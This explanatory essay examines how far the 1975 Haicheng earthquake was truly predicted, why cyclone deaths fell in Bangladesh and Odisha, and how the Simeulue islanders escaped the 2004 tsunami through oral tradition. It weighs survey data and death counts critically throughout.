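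These signals escalated about as clearly as signals from a fault ever do, but nobody could have known then that they were foreshocks. *A genuine quake prediction, or inspired guesswork?* explains that seismologists can call an earthquake a foreshock only after a bigger one has happened. Most swarms of small earthquakes die away, and this one seemed to be doing so, since the tremors became less frequent during the morning of 4 February. Officials issued a warning anyway. Scientists at Pinatubo faced much the same problem when gas emissions dropped, but they had other evidence that magma was rising.

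Jones, Wang and colleagues (1982) found in *The foreshock sequence of the February 4, 1975, Haicheng earthquake* that the tremors had formed a tight cluster that lengthened with time. This pattern might help distinguish foreshocks from ordinary swarms, but seeing it required carefully recalculating the tremors' locations, and the finding came seven years after the earthquake, too late to inform the warning in Liaoning.

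### The official account and the 2006 reconstruction

Adams's hosts told him that scientists had narrowed down the predicted place and time in stages over about five years. He found their accounts "remarkably consistent". The process appears less orderly in documents from the time and in the 2006 reconstruction.

| Date | What Chinese scientists told Adams in 1975 | What documents and the 2006 reconstruction indicate |
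|---|---|---|
| June 1974 | An earthquake of about magnitude 6 would strike southern Liaoning in 1974 or 1975 | An earthquake of magnitude 5 to 6 might strike that year or the next, in a region including Beijing, Tianjin and the northern Bohai Sea |
| January 1975 | The bureau expected a large earthquake in southern Liaoning shortly, and the counties heard this on 28 January | There was no official short-term prediction |
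| 4 February 1975 | Yingkou and Haicheng counties should expect an earthquake within two days | Some officials made predictions from the foreshocks, with the right place, no stated time and too small a magnitude |

The June 1974 entry in the right-hand column comes from a bureau report that Peng quotes, and the rest come from the reconstruction. Peng firmly believes in the prediction, which makes his quotation more telling. Beijing is more than 500 km from Haicheng, so a warning for a region that included both was far less precise than the one Adams heard about a year later. According to the same report, most seismologists expected a magnitude 7 earthquake somewhere in North China. With several forecasts on file for earthquakes of different sizes in different places, people could easily remember the right one afterwards.

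The two accounts of January are harder to reconcile. Adams writes that officials told the counties a large earthquake was imminent, while Wang and colleagues found no official prediction for the coming months. Both could be roughly true if the January notices were general alerts. Adams records that they went to places as far apart as Dalian and Dandong and gave no exact location. An alert like that can get people to prepare, as it seems to have done in Yingkou, but it gives them no reason to leave home on a particular night.

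Signs from the wells, the animals and the tilting ground had already put people on alert, but officials relied on the foreshocks to decide when to act. Kelly (2023), in *This Day in History*, quotes Wang and colleagues' conclusion that foreshocks alone triggered the final decisions.

Whether this counts as a prediction depends on the definition. The USGS requires a date and time, a place and a magnitude. Stricter definitions, such as one in *Earthquake forecasting* on Kris Yotam's wiki, also consider the forecaster's confidence, the probability of such an earthquake happening by chance, and whether the forecaster publishes failures as visibly as successes. The Haicheng warning had the right place and, at best, roughly the right time, but it fails most of the other tests. Susan Hough, a USGS seismologist, still called it the "first, and so far only, case where a large earthquake was predicted".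 That seems fair if it means that officials expected a damaging earthquake nearby very soon and acted on that expectation, but they did not have a method that could be applied to other faults.

### Who told people to leave?

The seismograph station at Shipengyu, a village in Yingkou County, reported the tremors to the provincial seismological bureau on 3 February. According to Peng, the bureau warned the Revolutionary Committee, then the provincial government, which telephoned an order to the whole province at 10:30 the next morning. At 2 p.m. the bureau met in Haicheng with the leaders of Haicheng and Yingkou counties and twelve army commanders. They decided to stop work at hazardous chemical plants, watch reservoirs, pack away delicate instruments and move people out of dangerous buildings. The county leaders had five and a half hours before the earthquake to get the decision to the villages.

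In many places local people had already acted. Some officials ordered evacuations after the strong tremor that morning, and some residents left without being told to. Cao Xianqing, a former army officer who ran Yingkou County's Earthquake Office, had been convinced since late January that a big earthquake was coming. He had organised rescue, transport and communications teams and arranged for thousands of items of winter clothing and about 25 tonnes of baked food. Such supplies probably mattered as much as the warning, because a family without them could not stay outdoors for long in subfreezing weather. At Shipengyu, a film projectionist who feared more tremors showed films outside to draw people from their homes.

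Science Friday, drawing on Wang and colleagues' work, describes the evacuation as uncoordinated and uneven. There seems to be no reliable count of how many people left. The evacuation order did not cover Anshan, a steel city of about a million people 50 km north of the epicentre, where shaking damaged chimneys but the steelworks kept running. Shorter accounts often omit these details. *Historic Earthquakes*, a USGS page, says officials ordered the evacuation of Haicheng, "population about 1 million", on the day before the earthquake. That figure is for the whole region, as the town had about 100,000 people, and the orders that Peng and Science Friday describe were issued on the day of the earthquake.

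### How many people died?

Kelly gives the official toll as under 300. Wang and colleagues found 2,041, and Surf Wiki gives a range from 1,328 to 2,041. The official figure is the least credible, since the government had a success to advertise and at first published no casualty figures. The 713 deaths that separate 1,328 from 2,041 might have occurred after the shaking, from cold or from fires in makeshift shelters. If so, the lower figure better measures deaths from the earthquake itself, while the higher one also includes deaths that resulted from sending families outdoors in February.

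Estimates of the toll without the warning are much higher. According to an account on a USGS website, 100,000 casualties "might ordinarily have been expected", given the hour, the cold and the population density. Casualties normally include the injured, so this is not an estimate of deaths alone, though readers could easily mistake it for one.

Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the low toll besides the evacuation. First, many of the region's houses had wooden frames and withstood the shaking reasonably well. Second, the earthquake struck at 7:36 in the evening, when people were home from work but not yet asleep. The most dangerous buildings were newer ones of unreinforced brick and concrete, such as schools, offices and department stores, and most of these were empty at that hour. The USGS account treats the hour as a reason to expect more casualties, but Wang and colleagues' argument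 is more convincing because they consider which buildings people were in.

The heavy damage reported does not necessarily contradict this, because a timber frame can hold up the roof when the walls fall, so people inside can survive even if the house is ruined. Adams was told that almost every house in the worst-hit zone had been destroyed, and according to the USGS account, almost 90% of Haicheng's structures were destroyed or seriously damaged. But Adams arrived when rebuilding was well under way, so he could not have seen which houses had collapsed on the people inside.

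A rough calculation shows how much depends on the missing head count. Suppose that everyone who died was indoors, and that the people who left would have faced the same risk as those who stayed. If D is the number of deaths and f the share of people who were outdoors, then

lives saved by being outdoors ≈ D × f / (1 − f)

Given the 2,041 deaths, being outdoors saved about 2,000 lives if half the population was outside, about 8,000 if 80% was, and about 18,000 if 90% was. Saving tens of thousands of lives would therefore have required more than 90% of people to be outdoors, which seems unlikely because the evacuation was uneven. These estimates would be too low if the villages that evacuated were also the ones that shook hardest. The official warning saved fewer people than the estimates suggest, because the tremors alone drove some people outdoors. Wang and colleagues conclude that the evacuation,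 the construction of the houses and the time of day together saved thousands of lives. The best way to separate these three effects would be to compare villages that evacuated with villages that did not, at the same distance from the fault.

### Tangshan, July 1976

At 3:42 a.m. on 28 July 1976, an earthquake of magnitude 7.8 destroyed the city of Tangshan, in Hebei province. Officials put the dead at about 242,000 in a region of 1.5 million people, and many outsiders believe the true number was two or three times as high. The same national bureau was responsible for earthquake prediction, and it was using the same methods after its recent success at Haicheng. Unlike Haicheng, Tangshan had no foreshocks in the months before the earthquake.

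Comparing Haicheng with Tangshan, where there was no warning, overstates how many lives the warning saved. About 16% of the region's people died at Tangshan, on the official count, compared with 0.2% at Haicheng. If the warning accounted for the whole difference, it would have saved some 160,000 lives. But the Tangshan earthquake was also larger, its fault ran directly beneath a city, and it struck while people slept.

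Peng blames people rather than the lack of foreshocks. From 12 to 21 July, scientists from several provinces met in Tangshan and reported many anomalies in the area. In his account, the chairman closed the meeting in a hurry to pursue his political career in Beijing and never told the State Council or the city about the danger. Two geologists had also named places near Tangshan where they expected earthquakes of about magnitude 7, and strong shocks hit both places after the main earthquake.

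Peng makes a stronger point about authority. After the bureau's 1974 report, Liaoning's provincial government led the group responsible for earthquakes there. The group that covered Tangshan brought together several cities, Hebei province and various institutes under the national bureau, and no provincial government in it had the right to order precautions. This difference probably mattered less than the lack of foreshocks at Tangshan. Even a bold mayor with Peng's list of anomalies would have known only that an earthquake was possible somewhere in the area, and could not have kept a city outdoors for weeks on that basis. Science Friday also mentions "interesting anomalies" that local amateurs had found, but similar reports from other places had not been followed by earthquakes.

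Qinglong, a county in the same province as Tangshan, reportedly lost almost nobody in the Tangshan earthquake. In the popular account, a local official brought a warning home from the July meeting and the county prepared in time. But Qinglong is more than 100 km from Tangshan and would probably have had few deaths in any case, because shaking weakens with distance. In Adams's figures for Haicheng, intensity on a twelve-point scale fell from at least IX in the worst-hit zone to VII in Liaoyang, 80 km away, and VI in Shenyang, 140 km away, where there was only a little minor damage. Tangshan's earthquake was stronger, so Qinglong would have shaken harder than a place at the same distance from Haicheng, and the preparations may well have saved people in weak houses. Showing that they made a larger difference would require comparing Qinglong with neighbouring counties that shook as hard and did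 not prepare.

### A pattern found afterwards

Some researchers think the anomalies did signal the coming earthquake. *Revisiting the predictability of the Haicheng and Tangshan earthquakes* (2020) counts anomalies over time across nine kinds of measurement, including ground level, magnetism, earth currents, and the level and radon content of well water. The data were reportedly available before each earthquake, and the combined count accelerated before both. If that acceleration were a real signal, the Tangshan earthquake would have been predictable without foreshocks.

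The acceleration calls for caution because the paper's mathematical model of it fits the Haicheng data poorly, and because the number of anomalies on record also depends on how hard people are looking. After June 1974, Liaoning added seismographs and put more emphasis on its volunteers' reports. Adams writes that by January 1975 people were making observations of all types "with increasing vigilance". Reports could have accelerated for that reason even if nothing in the ground had changed.

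The more basic problem is that the analysis has no data from quiet periods, so it cannot show how often anomalies accelerate when no earthquake follows. Suppose that an acceleration appears before 90% of large earthquakes and also in 5% of ordinary months, and that a given region has a large earthquake in one month out of 1,000. The chance that an acceleration means an earthquake is then

(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 1.8%

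or about 55 false alarms for each correct one. These numbers are invented, but the second of them, the rate in ordinary months, is the one that decides whether the method is useful, and two earthquakes chosen because they happened cannot supply it. A forecaster who publishes a prediction beforehand takes the risk of being wrong in public. Someone who searches old data for a pattern can try different ways of counting until one fits, even without meaning to.

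### Can anyone predict earthquakes now?

In the 1970s many seismologists expected routine prediction within a decade. American scientists set up a test at Parkfield in California, where earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had occurred every 22 years on average since 1857. They expected the next by 1993 and installed instruments throughout the area. It came in 2004, without any precursors, and a study of the earthquake concluded that "reliable short-term earthquake prediction still is not achievable".

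Most seismologists still hold that view, and many doubt they will ever be able to predict earthquakes. Some earthquakes have foreshocks, and some may release gas or change the water table, but no sign appears before all of them. Lucy Jones, who led the 1982 study of Haicheng's foreshocks, says an earthquake's size may not be knowable before it starts. The size depends on how far the break travels along the fault, and that may depend on what the break runs into on the way. Early-warning systems like Japan's instead detect earthquakes that have already begun, which gives people seconds or, at best, a minute or two of warning.

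Haicheng still has a special status, particularly in China. *Fluids Involved in the Occurrence of the 1975 Ms 7.3 Haicheng Earthquake* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the only major earthquake with a successful official short-term prediction, a stronger claim than Wang and colleagues' reconstruction supports. Some Chinese experts have also remained hopeful about prediction. One, named Sun, told China Daily (2010) that he believed the authorities would one day predict every earthquake, but that for now "the government can't evacuate people for every mad bark or slight tremor."

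## Why do cyclones now kill far fewer people in Bangladesh and Odisha?

Cyclones are much easier to predict than earthquakes because satellites can track them across the Bay of Bengal for days. Storm surges cause many of the deaths, and people can escape them by sheltering somewhere high and sturdy. In 1970 a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. Cyclone Sidr killed about 3,400 there in 2007, and later storms have killed fewer. In the Indian state of Odisha, on the same bay, a cyclone killed about 10,000 people in 1999, but strong storms since then have killed far fewer. Officials usually credit warnings and evacuation, which have saved many lives but probably do not explain the whole decline.

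### Warnings before the worst storms

By a widely repeated estimate, about 90% of the people in the path of the 1970 Bhola cyclone knew a storm was coming, but only about 1% took refuge in a strong building. Few such buildings existed. After cyclones in 1960 and 1961 killed about 20,000 people, the government responded by building 132 two-storey council offices whose upper floors could serve as shelters, according to *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters and the imperative of implementing disaster-resilient community-based housing*. The official death toll for 1970 is about 300,000, as Chowdhury (2026) reports in *Bay of Bengal's October cyclones grow 'less frequent, more intense'*, and other estimates run to 500,000.

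By the time the next storm of that strength struck, on the night of 29 April 1991, Bangladesh had satellite data and more than 20,000 warning volunteers. The surge was up to 30 feet (9 m) high, according to *The Bangladesh Cyclone of 1991* (Chowdhury, 1993). *Cyclone Aftermath* (Chowdhury, Choudhury and colleagues) brings together several surveys from the following months, the largest covering 2,000 households in badly hit areas. Nearly three-quarters of the people interviewed had heard a warning, but at least three-quarters did not believe that a major cyclone would hit them.

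They had reasons for their disbelief. In the previous eleven years, 59 depressions had formed in the bay, and officials had issued a "great danger" signal about once every two years. People on Kutubdia island had last seen a big cyclone in 1960 and associated such storms with autumn, not April. The air force and navy seem to have been just as sceptical, since they left aircraft and ships unsecured despite repeated broadcasts.

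Signals 8, 9 and 10 all meant equal danger and differed only in the storm's expected path relative to the port of Chittagong, but people also mistook 10 for the worst. The scale's designers made it for ports and ships, not villagers. At Pinatubo, officials at least understood that each higher alert level was more serious.

Even people who believed the warning often had nowhere to go. Each official shelter had room for up to 2,000 people but had to serve 7,700, so the shelters could hold about a quarter of the population. Most people did not move until the water was in their courtyards, and by then it had covered the paths to the shelters.

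The official toll for 1991 is about 138,000, but Chowdhury and colleagues put it at 67,226. They estimated 9,778 deaths on Kutubdia, where the government had reported 19,133, and reduced an early national total by the same proportion. This assumes that officials overcounted everywhere as much as on Kutubdia, so the true number could lie anywhere between the two national figures.

India's forecasters also warned of the super cyclone that struck Odisha on 29 October 1999, but the state had few places to send people. The storm raged for 30 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Cyclone Dana triggers heavy rainfall, uproots trees, snaps power lines*. *Revisiting the Tsunami*, a review of the health effects of floods, credits the existing Red Cross shelters with saving many thousands of lives that year.

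### From forecast to shelter

Bangladesh's government and its Red Crescent Society set up the Cyclone Preparedness Programme in 1972. *Hazard Warnings and Compliance with Evacuation Orders* (Paul, 2008) describes how it worked when Cyclone Sidr struck. The Storm Warning Center, part of the national meteorological department, prepares the forecast from its own observations and from American and Japanese satellite data. It sends warnings to a national committee chaired by the prime minister, to broadcasters and local administrations, and to the programme's office in Dhaka.

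The programme then radios the warning to 32 sub-district offices, which alert 2,845 village teams. Each team has ten men and five women, for a total of 42,675 volunteers. Villagers choose them, and most are teachers, social workers or community leaders. They go round with megaphones and hand sirens, knock on doors and help people reach a shelter. In Paul's survey after Sidr, 73% of those who received a warning named the volunteers as a source, while 16% named radio and 8% television. Since 2009 people have also been able to hear forecasts by phone.

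The shelters are multi-storey buildings raised above the ground, and each holds 500 to 2,500 people. The authorities have also built earth mounds, called killas, on which 300 to 400 animals can stand above the flood. Embankments run along much of the coast. Engineers built the first ones in the 1960s to keep salt water off the fields, and extended them when they proved useful against surges.

Odisha relies more on government staff than Bangladesh does. After the 1999 storm, the state created a disaster management authority, which builds shelters and runs regular drills in coastal villages. The state later formed its own rescue force. When the India Meteorological Department forecasts a dangerous storm, state and district officials order people out of low-lying villages and help move them. Before Cyclone Dana in October 2024, they moved nearly 600,000 people from 11 coastal districts, according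 to Hindustan Times.

Before Cyclone Arnab in October 2026, Odisha deployed 313 response teams and had 2,037 shelters ready, according to ETV Bharat's *Cyclone Arnab LIVE* (2026). Officials moved more than 100,000 people to shelters and about 2,200 pregnant women to hospitals, Down To Earth reports in *Cyclone Arnab batters southern Odisha, over 100,000 evacuated*. The responsible minister said the state aimed for zero loss of life.

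### The storms compared

| Storm | Wind near landfall (km/h) | Surge (m) | People evacuated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhola, 1970 | 185 | Similar to 1991 | Very few | 300,000 to 500,000 |
| Bangladesh, 1991 | 225 | Up to 9 | About 30% of surveyed households | 67,000 to 139,000 |
| Odisha, 1999 | 260 | 5 to 6 | — | About 10,000 |
| Sidr, Bangladesh, 2007 | 215 | Up to 6 | 3.2 million | 3,363 to 4,234 |
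| Phailin, Odisha, 2013 | About 200 | 2 to 3 | About 1 million | Fewer than 50 |
| Fani, Odisha, 2019 | About 180 | About 1.5 | More than 1 million | Fewer than 100 |
| Bulbul, Bangladesh and India, 2019 | Up to 120 | — | 2.1 million in Bangladesh | 24 |
| Amphan, India and Bangladesh, 2020 | About 160 | 4 to 5 | About 3 million | More than 100 |
| Sitrang, Bangladesh, 2022 | — | — | About 1 million | At least 24 |
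| Dana, Odisha, 2024 | 100 to 110 | — | Nearly 600,000 in Odisha | None reported by the next morning |
| Arnab, Andhra Pradesh and Odisha, 2026 | 125 to 135 | — | More than 180,000 | 6 |

Dashes mark missing figures. The figures for Phailin and Fani, the 1999 wind and surge, and Amphan's wind, surge and evacuation are widely reported round numbers. Wind speeds are only roughly comparable because agencies average them over different intervals. Down To Earth's *Cyclone Arnab's aftermath* (2026) reports that the Indian department recorded 150 to 160 km/h at Arnab's peak, while an American military centre estimated about 222 km/h.

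*Six killed in cyclone off India's eastern coast* (2026) gives the official toll of six for Arnab and also mentions a newspaper's count of nine. Odisha had reported no deaths by the day of landfall, but the storm came ashore in neighbouring Andhra Pradesh, so it was a mild test of Odisha's system.

In recent storms, few of the reported deaths were from drowning in the storm surge. Cyclone Bulbul killed 12 people in Bangladesh, 11 of whom died under falling trees, according to TRT World's *Cyclone Bulbul death toll rises to 24 in South Asia*. After Cyclone Sitrang, an official attributed most of the first 14 deaths to falling trees, according to TRT World's *Deadly Bangladesh cyclone forces million to seek shelter*. This pattern could result from evacuation of the low-lying coast or from a modest surge.

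### Who survived the 1991 surge?

The clearest evidence that shelter saves lives comes from comparing people who went through the same storm. In *Risk factors for mortality in the Bangladesh cyclone of 1991*, Bern, Sniezek and colleagues (1993) surveyed 45 clusters of houses that had been home to 1,123 people. Nearly 22% of those who did not reach a brick or concrete building died, while everyone who reached one survived.

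The clusters were not a random sample, so the 22% does not describe the whole coast. People in the sample who reached a strong building were probably also younger, fitter or closer to one than the rest. This could explain part of the difference in survival but hardly all of it, given that none of them died. However, eight people died from crowding and suffocation on the night of the storm in the 25 official shelters that Chowdhury and colleagues describe.

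The researchers estimated that at least 20% more people would have died in the surveyed areas without the official shelters. They also calculated the cost per life saved. A shelter for 2,000 people cost 2.5 million taka, or about $66,000. In an area where 413 of every 1,000 unsheltered people died, a full shelter would save 826 people, at about $80 each.

That figure is a best case, in which everyone in the shelter would otherwise have had no refuge and a storm this severe strikes while the building stands. If the chance of such a storm were one in ten, the expected cost would be about $800 per life, which is still low.

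Women and children were in the most danger. Bern and colleagues found that 26% of children under ten and 31% of women over 40 died. *Lived-Experience of Women's Well-Being in the Cyclone Shelters of Coastal Bangladesh* attributes women's late departures partly to the expectation that they stay indoors, look after children and the elderly, and keep away from men outside the family.

In the household survey, 704 of the 1,206 dead were female, or 58%, and nearly three-quarters of the dead were children under 15. If the survey is even roughly representative, the same article's claim that women made up 93% of the dead in 1991 cannot be right.

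### Who left before Sidr?

Cyclone Sidr came ashore on the night of 15 November 2007. The government began issuing warnings five days earlier and raised its highest danger signal about 27 hours before landfall. About three months later, Paul and two interviewers surveyed 257 households in 13 badly hit villages. About 78% of respondents had heard the warning, but nearly 60% of them heard it only about two hours before the storm arrived. In 33% of the households, someone had left for a safer place.

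Respondents in the 172 households that stayed could give more than one reason.

| Reason for staying | Share of households that stayed |
|---|---|
| No shelter in the area | 27% |
| Nearest shelter too far away | 20% |
| Fatalism, or earlier top-level signals with no cyclone | Nearly 20% |
| A false tsunami warning two months earlier | Nearly 19% |
| Shelter already full or overcrowded | Nearly 17% |
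| Fear of thieves | 15% |
| No experience of a cyclone | Nearly 15% |
| Confidence in their own house | 12% |
| Doubt that the shelter would hold | Nearly 12% |
| Trust in the embankments | 10% |

Distance to a public shelter made a large difference. About 52% of households within a mile of one left, compared with 8% of those further away. Among households that trusted the warning, 73% left, compared with 10% of those that did not. This gap is larger, but Paul asked about trust after the storm, when people who had stayed might have remembered more doubt than they felt at the time. Distance is better evidence because hindsight does not change it.

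Owning cattle also held people back. About 27% of households with cattle left, compared with 40% of those without. The killas (raised mounds for livestock) were separate from the shelters, so families had to take their animals to a killa and then hurry to a shelter. Only 14% of the richest households left, mainly because their houses were stronger, and many of them took in neighbours.

In Bagerhat district, officials moved people to shelters on 14 November because they expected Cyclone Sidr by noon. When it did not come, many went home, and the storm struck the following night. Elsewhere, volunteers could not use their megaphones because they had no working batteries. ADRC, an Asian disaster-reduction centre, visited shelters built for 500 people where about 2,000 had stood all night and survived.

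### How much of the fall is due to warnings?

Haque, Hashizume and colleagues, in *Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh*, describe a more than 100-fold fall in cyclone deaths, from 500,000 in 1970 to 4,234 in 2007. The size of the fall depends on which storms and death counts are compared. Paul puts the deaths from Cyclone Sidr, the 2007 storm, at 3,406. That is about 41 times fewer than the official toll for the 1991 cyclone, and about 20 times fewer than Chowdhury and colleagues' lower estimate for 1991. All of these reductions are large, and they happened while the coastal population was growing, but each compares only two storms.

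Sidr was similar in magnitude to the 1991 storm but killed fewer people, a difference widely attributed to forecasts, warnings and evacuation, as Paul (2009) notes in *Why relatively fewer people died?* However, Sidr had a lower surge and came ashore beside the Sundarbans, the world's largest mangrove forest, destroying almost a third of it. The 1991 storm hit the coast and islands around Chittagong. The tide also matters, because a surge at high tide floods further inland than the same surge at low tide.

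In the village of Char Khali, nobody issued a warning before Sidr and nobody used the shelter in the middle of the village. Of the 1,043 residents, 74 died, or about 7%, which is a third of the death rate that Bern and colleagues found among unsheltered people in 1991. This suggests that Sidr was less deadly than the 1991 cyclone even where the warning system failed completely, though one village is not enough to establish that.

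The deaths in Char Khali also allow a rough estimate of how many lives a warning might save. In Paul's survey, at most about 35% of the households within a mile of a public shelter went to one. If the same share of Char Khali's residents had gone to theirs, and they would otherwise have been as likely to die as their neighbours, about 26 of the 74 people who died would have lived.

The surveys do not suggest that many more people evacuated in 2007 than in 1991. Paul compares his 33% for 2007 with 30.5% of households in a survey after the 1991 storm. He also concludes that Sidr's warnings reached more people, based on a 1991 figure of about 60%. But Chowdhury and colleagues put the 1991 figure at nearly three-quarters, which would make the improvement very small. These comparisons are rough because the surveys covered different districts and may have asked different questions. Even so, a rise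 of a few percentage points in evacuation cannot explain a 20-fold fall in deaths.

The government estimated that 3.2 million of 8 million coastal residents left before Sidr. If they would have faced the same average risk as those who stayed, the formula used for Haicheng gives a minimum of about 2,300 lives saved by evacuation (3,406 × 0.4 / 0.6). The true number is probably much higher, because officials concentrated on evacuating the most exposed places, where the risk was many times the average. If the evacuees' risk was ten times that of the people who stayed, evacuation saved about 23,000 lives.

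Better houses and roads also helped, partly by making evacuation easier. In the 1991 household survey, over 90% of the houses were made of bamboo, thatch and similar materials, and the storm completely destroyed 93% of the houses surveyed. *Factors of cyclone disaster deaths in coastal Bangladesh*, based on interviews with 362 residents, reports improvements in housing as well as in warnings and evacuation. A sturdier house protects its owners and can also shelter their neighbours. In Paul's survey, nearly 9% of households sheltered with a neighbour.

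About a million people in Odisha evacuated before Cyclone Phailin, and fewer than 50 died, compared with about 10,000 in the 1999 cyclone. Phailin's winds were strong enough to make it a serious test of the evacuation, but its surge was about half as high as in 1999, so the evacuation doesn't account for all of the difference in deaths.

Haque and colleagues write that shelters, embankments and awareness campaigns appear to have saved "millions of lives", though they acknowledge that no scientific evidence shows the precise effect of these measures on deaths. The figure is hard to believe, given their own estimate that cyclones killed about 718,000 people in Bangladesh over 50 years. Comparisons within one storm support a more modest claim, since people who reached strong buildings survived far more often and people with a shelter nearby were far more likely to evacuate.

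### Cyclone Nargis, 2008

Six months after Sidr, Cyclone Nargis struck Myanmar with winds of over 200 km/h, according to Haque and colleagues. More than 140,000 people died or were presumed dead, about 40 times as many as in Sidr. As at Bhola and in Odisha, forecasters had seen the storm coming, this time several days ahead, but little of their warning reached the public. Haque and colleagues also report that local authorities did little to prepare, boats were in short supply, and no information about cyclone shelters had been published.

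When Nargis struck, Myanmar lacked most of what Bangladesh had by then, including village volunteers, shelters and an official body with a practised routine. The people of the Irrawaddy delta also had no memory of a comparable cyclone. Because these differences were all present at once, it is impossible to tell from Nargis which mattered most. The delta is low and flat, so a better warning would have saved more people if they had also had somewhere to go.

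But by the official count, the 1991 storm killed nearly as many people as Nargis, even though Bangladesh's warning programme was then 19 years old.

### Why one disaster was not enough

In 1991 Bangladesh already had three of the four proposed conditions. The programme had a clear duty to warn, people could look back to the 1970 cyclone, and the storm grew stronger as it approached. The fourth, that protective action be easy, was not met for families that had to leave their belongings unguarded and walk miles to a crowded building. The warnings also lacked credibility, which is not one of the four conditions.

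The reforms after the 1970 storm dealt mainly with forecasting and spreading warnings. *Increasing the provision of mental health care for vulnerable, disaster-affected people* notes that the storm helped bring about major political changes. The new state of Bangladesh founded its preparedness programme the year after independence. But concrete shelters cost far more than volunteers with megaphones, and the shelter programme stopped several times.

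The programme also concentrated on the offshore islands, where earlier cyclones had done the most damage, so the islands received more shelters and better-organised volunteers than the mainland coast. In 1991 far fewer people heard the warning on the mainland than on the islands. Khankhanabad, a mainland area where very few people heard it, had the highest death rate of the areas surveyed.

In May 1985 a cyclone killed an estimated 11,000 people in Bangladesh, although forecasters had detected it early, according to *Cyclone Deaths in Bangladesh, May 1985* (Siddique and Euosof, 2012). On the island of Urir Char, which had no shelters, the families studied lost 40% of their members. India's prime minister later funded a shelter there.

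*Competing Constructions of Calamity* (Dove and Khan, 2021) describes an international debate after the 1991 cyclone over whether the disaster was natural and called for relief, or had social and political causes and called for structural change. A government that sees such disasters as natural has less reason to build shelters before the next storm.

Many shelters were built after the 1991 cyclone, and where people remembered the storm, they used them. During the May 1994 cyclone, 80% of residents in the affected areas took shelter outside their homes, according to USAID, the American aid agency. On Kutubdia, which the 1991 storm had hit hardest, about 73% went to an official cyclone shelter. Recent memories of 1991 probably helped, as did the added shelters, since 90% of those surveyed thought there was more shelter space than in 1991.

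Sidr then struck the southwestern coast, which had not been through the 1991 disaster. In the villages surveyed in Pirojpur district, shelters were about five miles apart on average, and 85% of households stayed at home. After that storm, the government began building 2,000 more shelters. In one coastal settlement project, the share of households with a shelter nearby rose from 9% in 2012 to 87% in 2016, according to CDSP's *Rapid survey of cyclone shelters*.

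It also took more than one disaster for Odisha to reform. According to Down To Earth, a cyclone killed about 5,000 people there in 1971, but the state created its disaster management authority only after the 1999 storm.

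## How did the people of Simeulue escape the 2004 tsunami without an official warning?

The people of Simeulue, an Indonesian island off the coast of Sumatra, survived the 2004 tsunami largely because they knew a story about an earlier one and ran for the hills. On 26 December, an earthquake of about magnitude 9.3 began 40 km from the island's northern tip and set off a tsunami across the Indian Ocean, which had no warning system. The islanders had between 8 and 20 minutes to escape, whereas Bangladesh and Odisha usually have days to prepare for a cyclone. McAdoo, Dengler and colleagues (2006) report in *Smong* that, according to local officials, the tsunami killed only seven of the island's 78,128 people.

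### The tsunami of 1907

On 4 January 1907 a tsunami struck Simeulue and the neighbouring island of Nias. In *Reassessment of the 1907 Sumatra "Tsunami Earthquake"*, Martin, Li and colleagues (2019) found from Dutch colonial newspapers and official letters that at least 1,818 people had died on Simeulue, and that the sea had run more than a kilometre inland in places. According to the island's own legend, up to 70% of the population died, and survivors found bodies in the tops of coconut trees more than 10 m high.

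Islanders call such an event smong, a word from the local Devayan language. It refers to the whole sequence of earthquake, retreating sea and giant wave (Rahman, Sakurai and colleagues, 2022). People pass the story on in songs called nandong, spoken tales and rhymed advice. Mohd Riswan, a 72-year-old islander interviewed for The World's *Some People on Indonesia's Simeulue Island Relied on Folklore* (2024), remembers it as a bedtime story from his father. *What's in a name*, a study of the tradition, examines how a specific word for the hazard helped islanders remember it for a century. The word can also serve as an alarm, because everyone who knows the story knows what to do when someone shouts it.

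The story teaches people to run to high ground after a strong earthquake, especially if the sea withdraws. In the version that McAdoo and colleagues recorded, about a minute of significant shaking is reason enough to run. The Earth Observatory of Singapore's *The Legend that Saves Lives* (2020) describes two signs, violent shaking and a retreating sea. When the wave is only minutes away, people who wait to see the sea retreat lose some of the time they need to escape.

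### Minutes to reach the hills

McAdoo and colleagues made three field trips to Simeulue, where they measured the wave's height and how far inland it reached, studied the terrain, and asked survivors how they had known what to do. Every survivor they interviewed knew about the 1907 tsunami and knew to run. They don't report how many people they interviewed. They could speak only to survivors, but that matters little because almost everyone survived.

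In Langi, a village of about 800 people on the north coast, the wave arrived 8 minutes after the shaking stopped. It was 10 to 15 m high and left only the concrete foundations of the houses. The residents had already climbed to ground about 30 m above the sea, and none of them died.

People further south had more time. The average across the island was about 20 minutes, enough to walk up to 2 km to the ridges. The waves in the south averaged 3 m but destroyed up to 70% of the buildings in some places. Near Sineubuk, on the southeast coast, families gathered on a ridge where bamboo frames were already standing and threw tarpaulins over them to make shelters. Residents said the community had built the frames for tsunami evacuation, without government help. McAdoo and colleagues could not establish whether people had maintained this meeting place since 1907 or had also used it for something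 else.

Counts of the dead differ. The Asian Disaster Reduction Center reports eight deaths on the island. McAdoo and colleagues cite a United Nations count of 35 for the earthquake and tsunami together. Of those, 22 were in the district around the capital, Sinabang, which the tsunami did not flood, so the researchers assume that the earthquake caused most of them. *Ethnic groups' response to the 26 December 2004 earthquake and tsunami* (Gaillard, Clavé and colleagues, 2008) gives a count of 44. According to the Bushfire and Natural Hazards CRC, an Australian research centre, islanders insist that the wave killed only one man, named Laksahmin, and that the earthquake killed six others. Even the highest count is less than 0.06% of the population.

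Another tsunami hit Simeulue on 28 March 2005, after a magnitude 8.7 earthquake. The earthquake killed more than 100 people on the island, but the tsunami caused none of the recorded deaths. McAdoo and colleagues count this as a second success for the oral history, but it is weaker evidence. They report that many people were still living in inland camps after the December disaster, so they were out of the water's reach before the earthquake.

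### Why nobody needed a forecaster

The earthquake was the warning, and it reached everyone on the island at once. Each family could interpret it and act without waiting for a scientist, a broadcaster or a governor. This removed most of the steps at which warnings fail. In Cyclone Sidr, for example, people died because warnings moved too slowly from forecasters to villages.

A modern warning system would not have been fast enough for Langi. McAdoo and colleagues estimate that scientists would have needed at least 10 minutes to analyse the data and judge whether a tsunami was likely. The wave would have reached the village before officials could then get a warning to this remote coast.

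But the islanders' method works only near the source of a tsunami. People in Sri Lanka, the Maldives and East Africa did not feel the earthquake, so they needed somebody to detect the tsunami and warn them. The wave took hours to reach some of those coasts, which left plenty of time for a warning.

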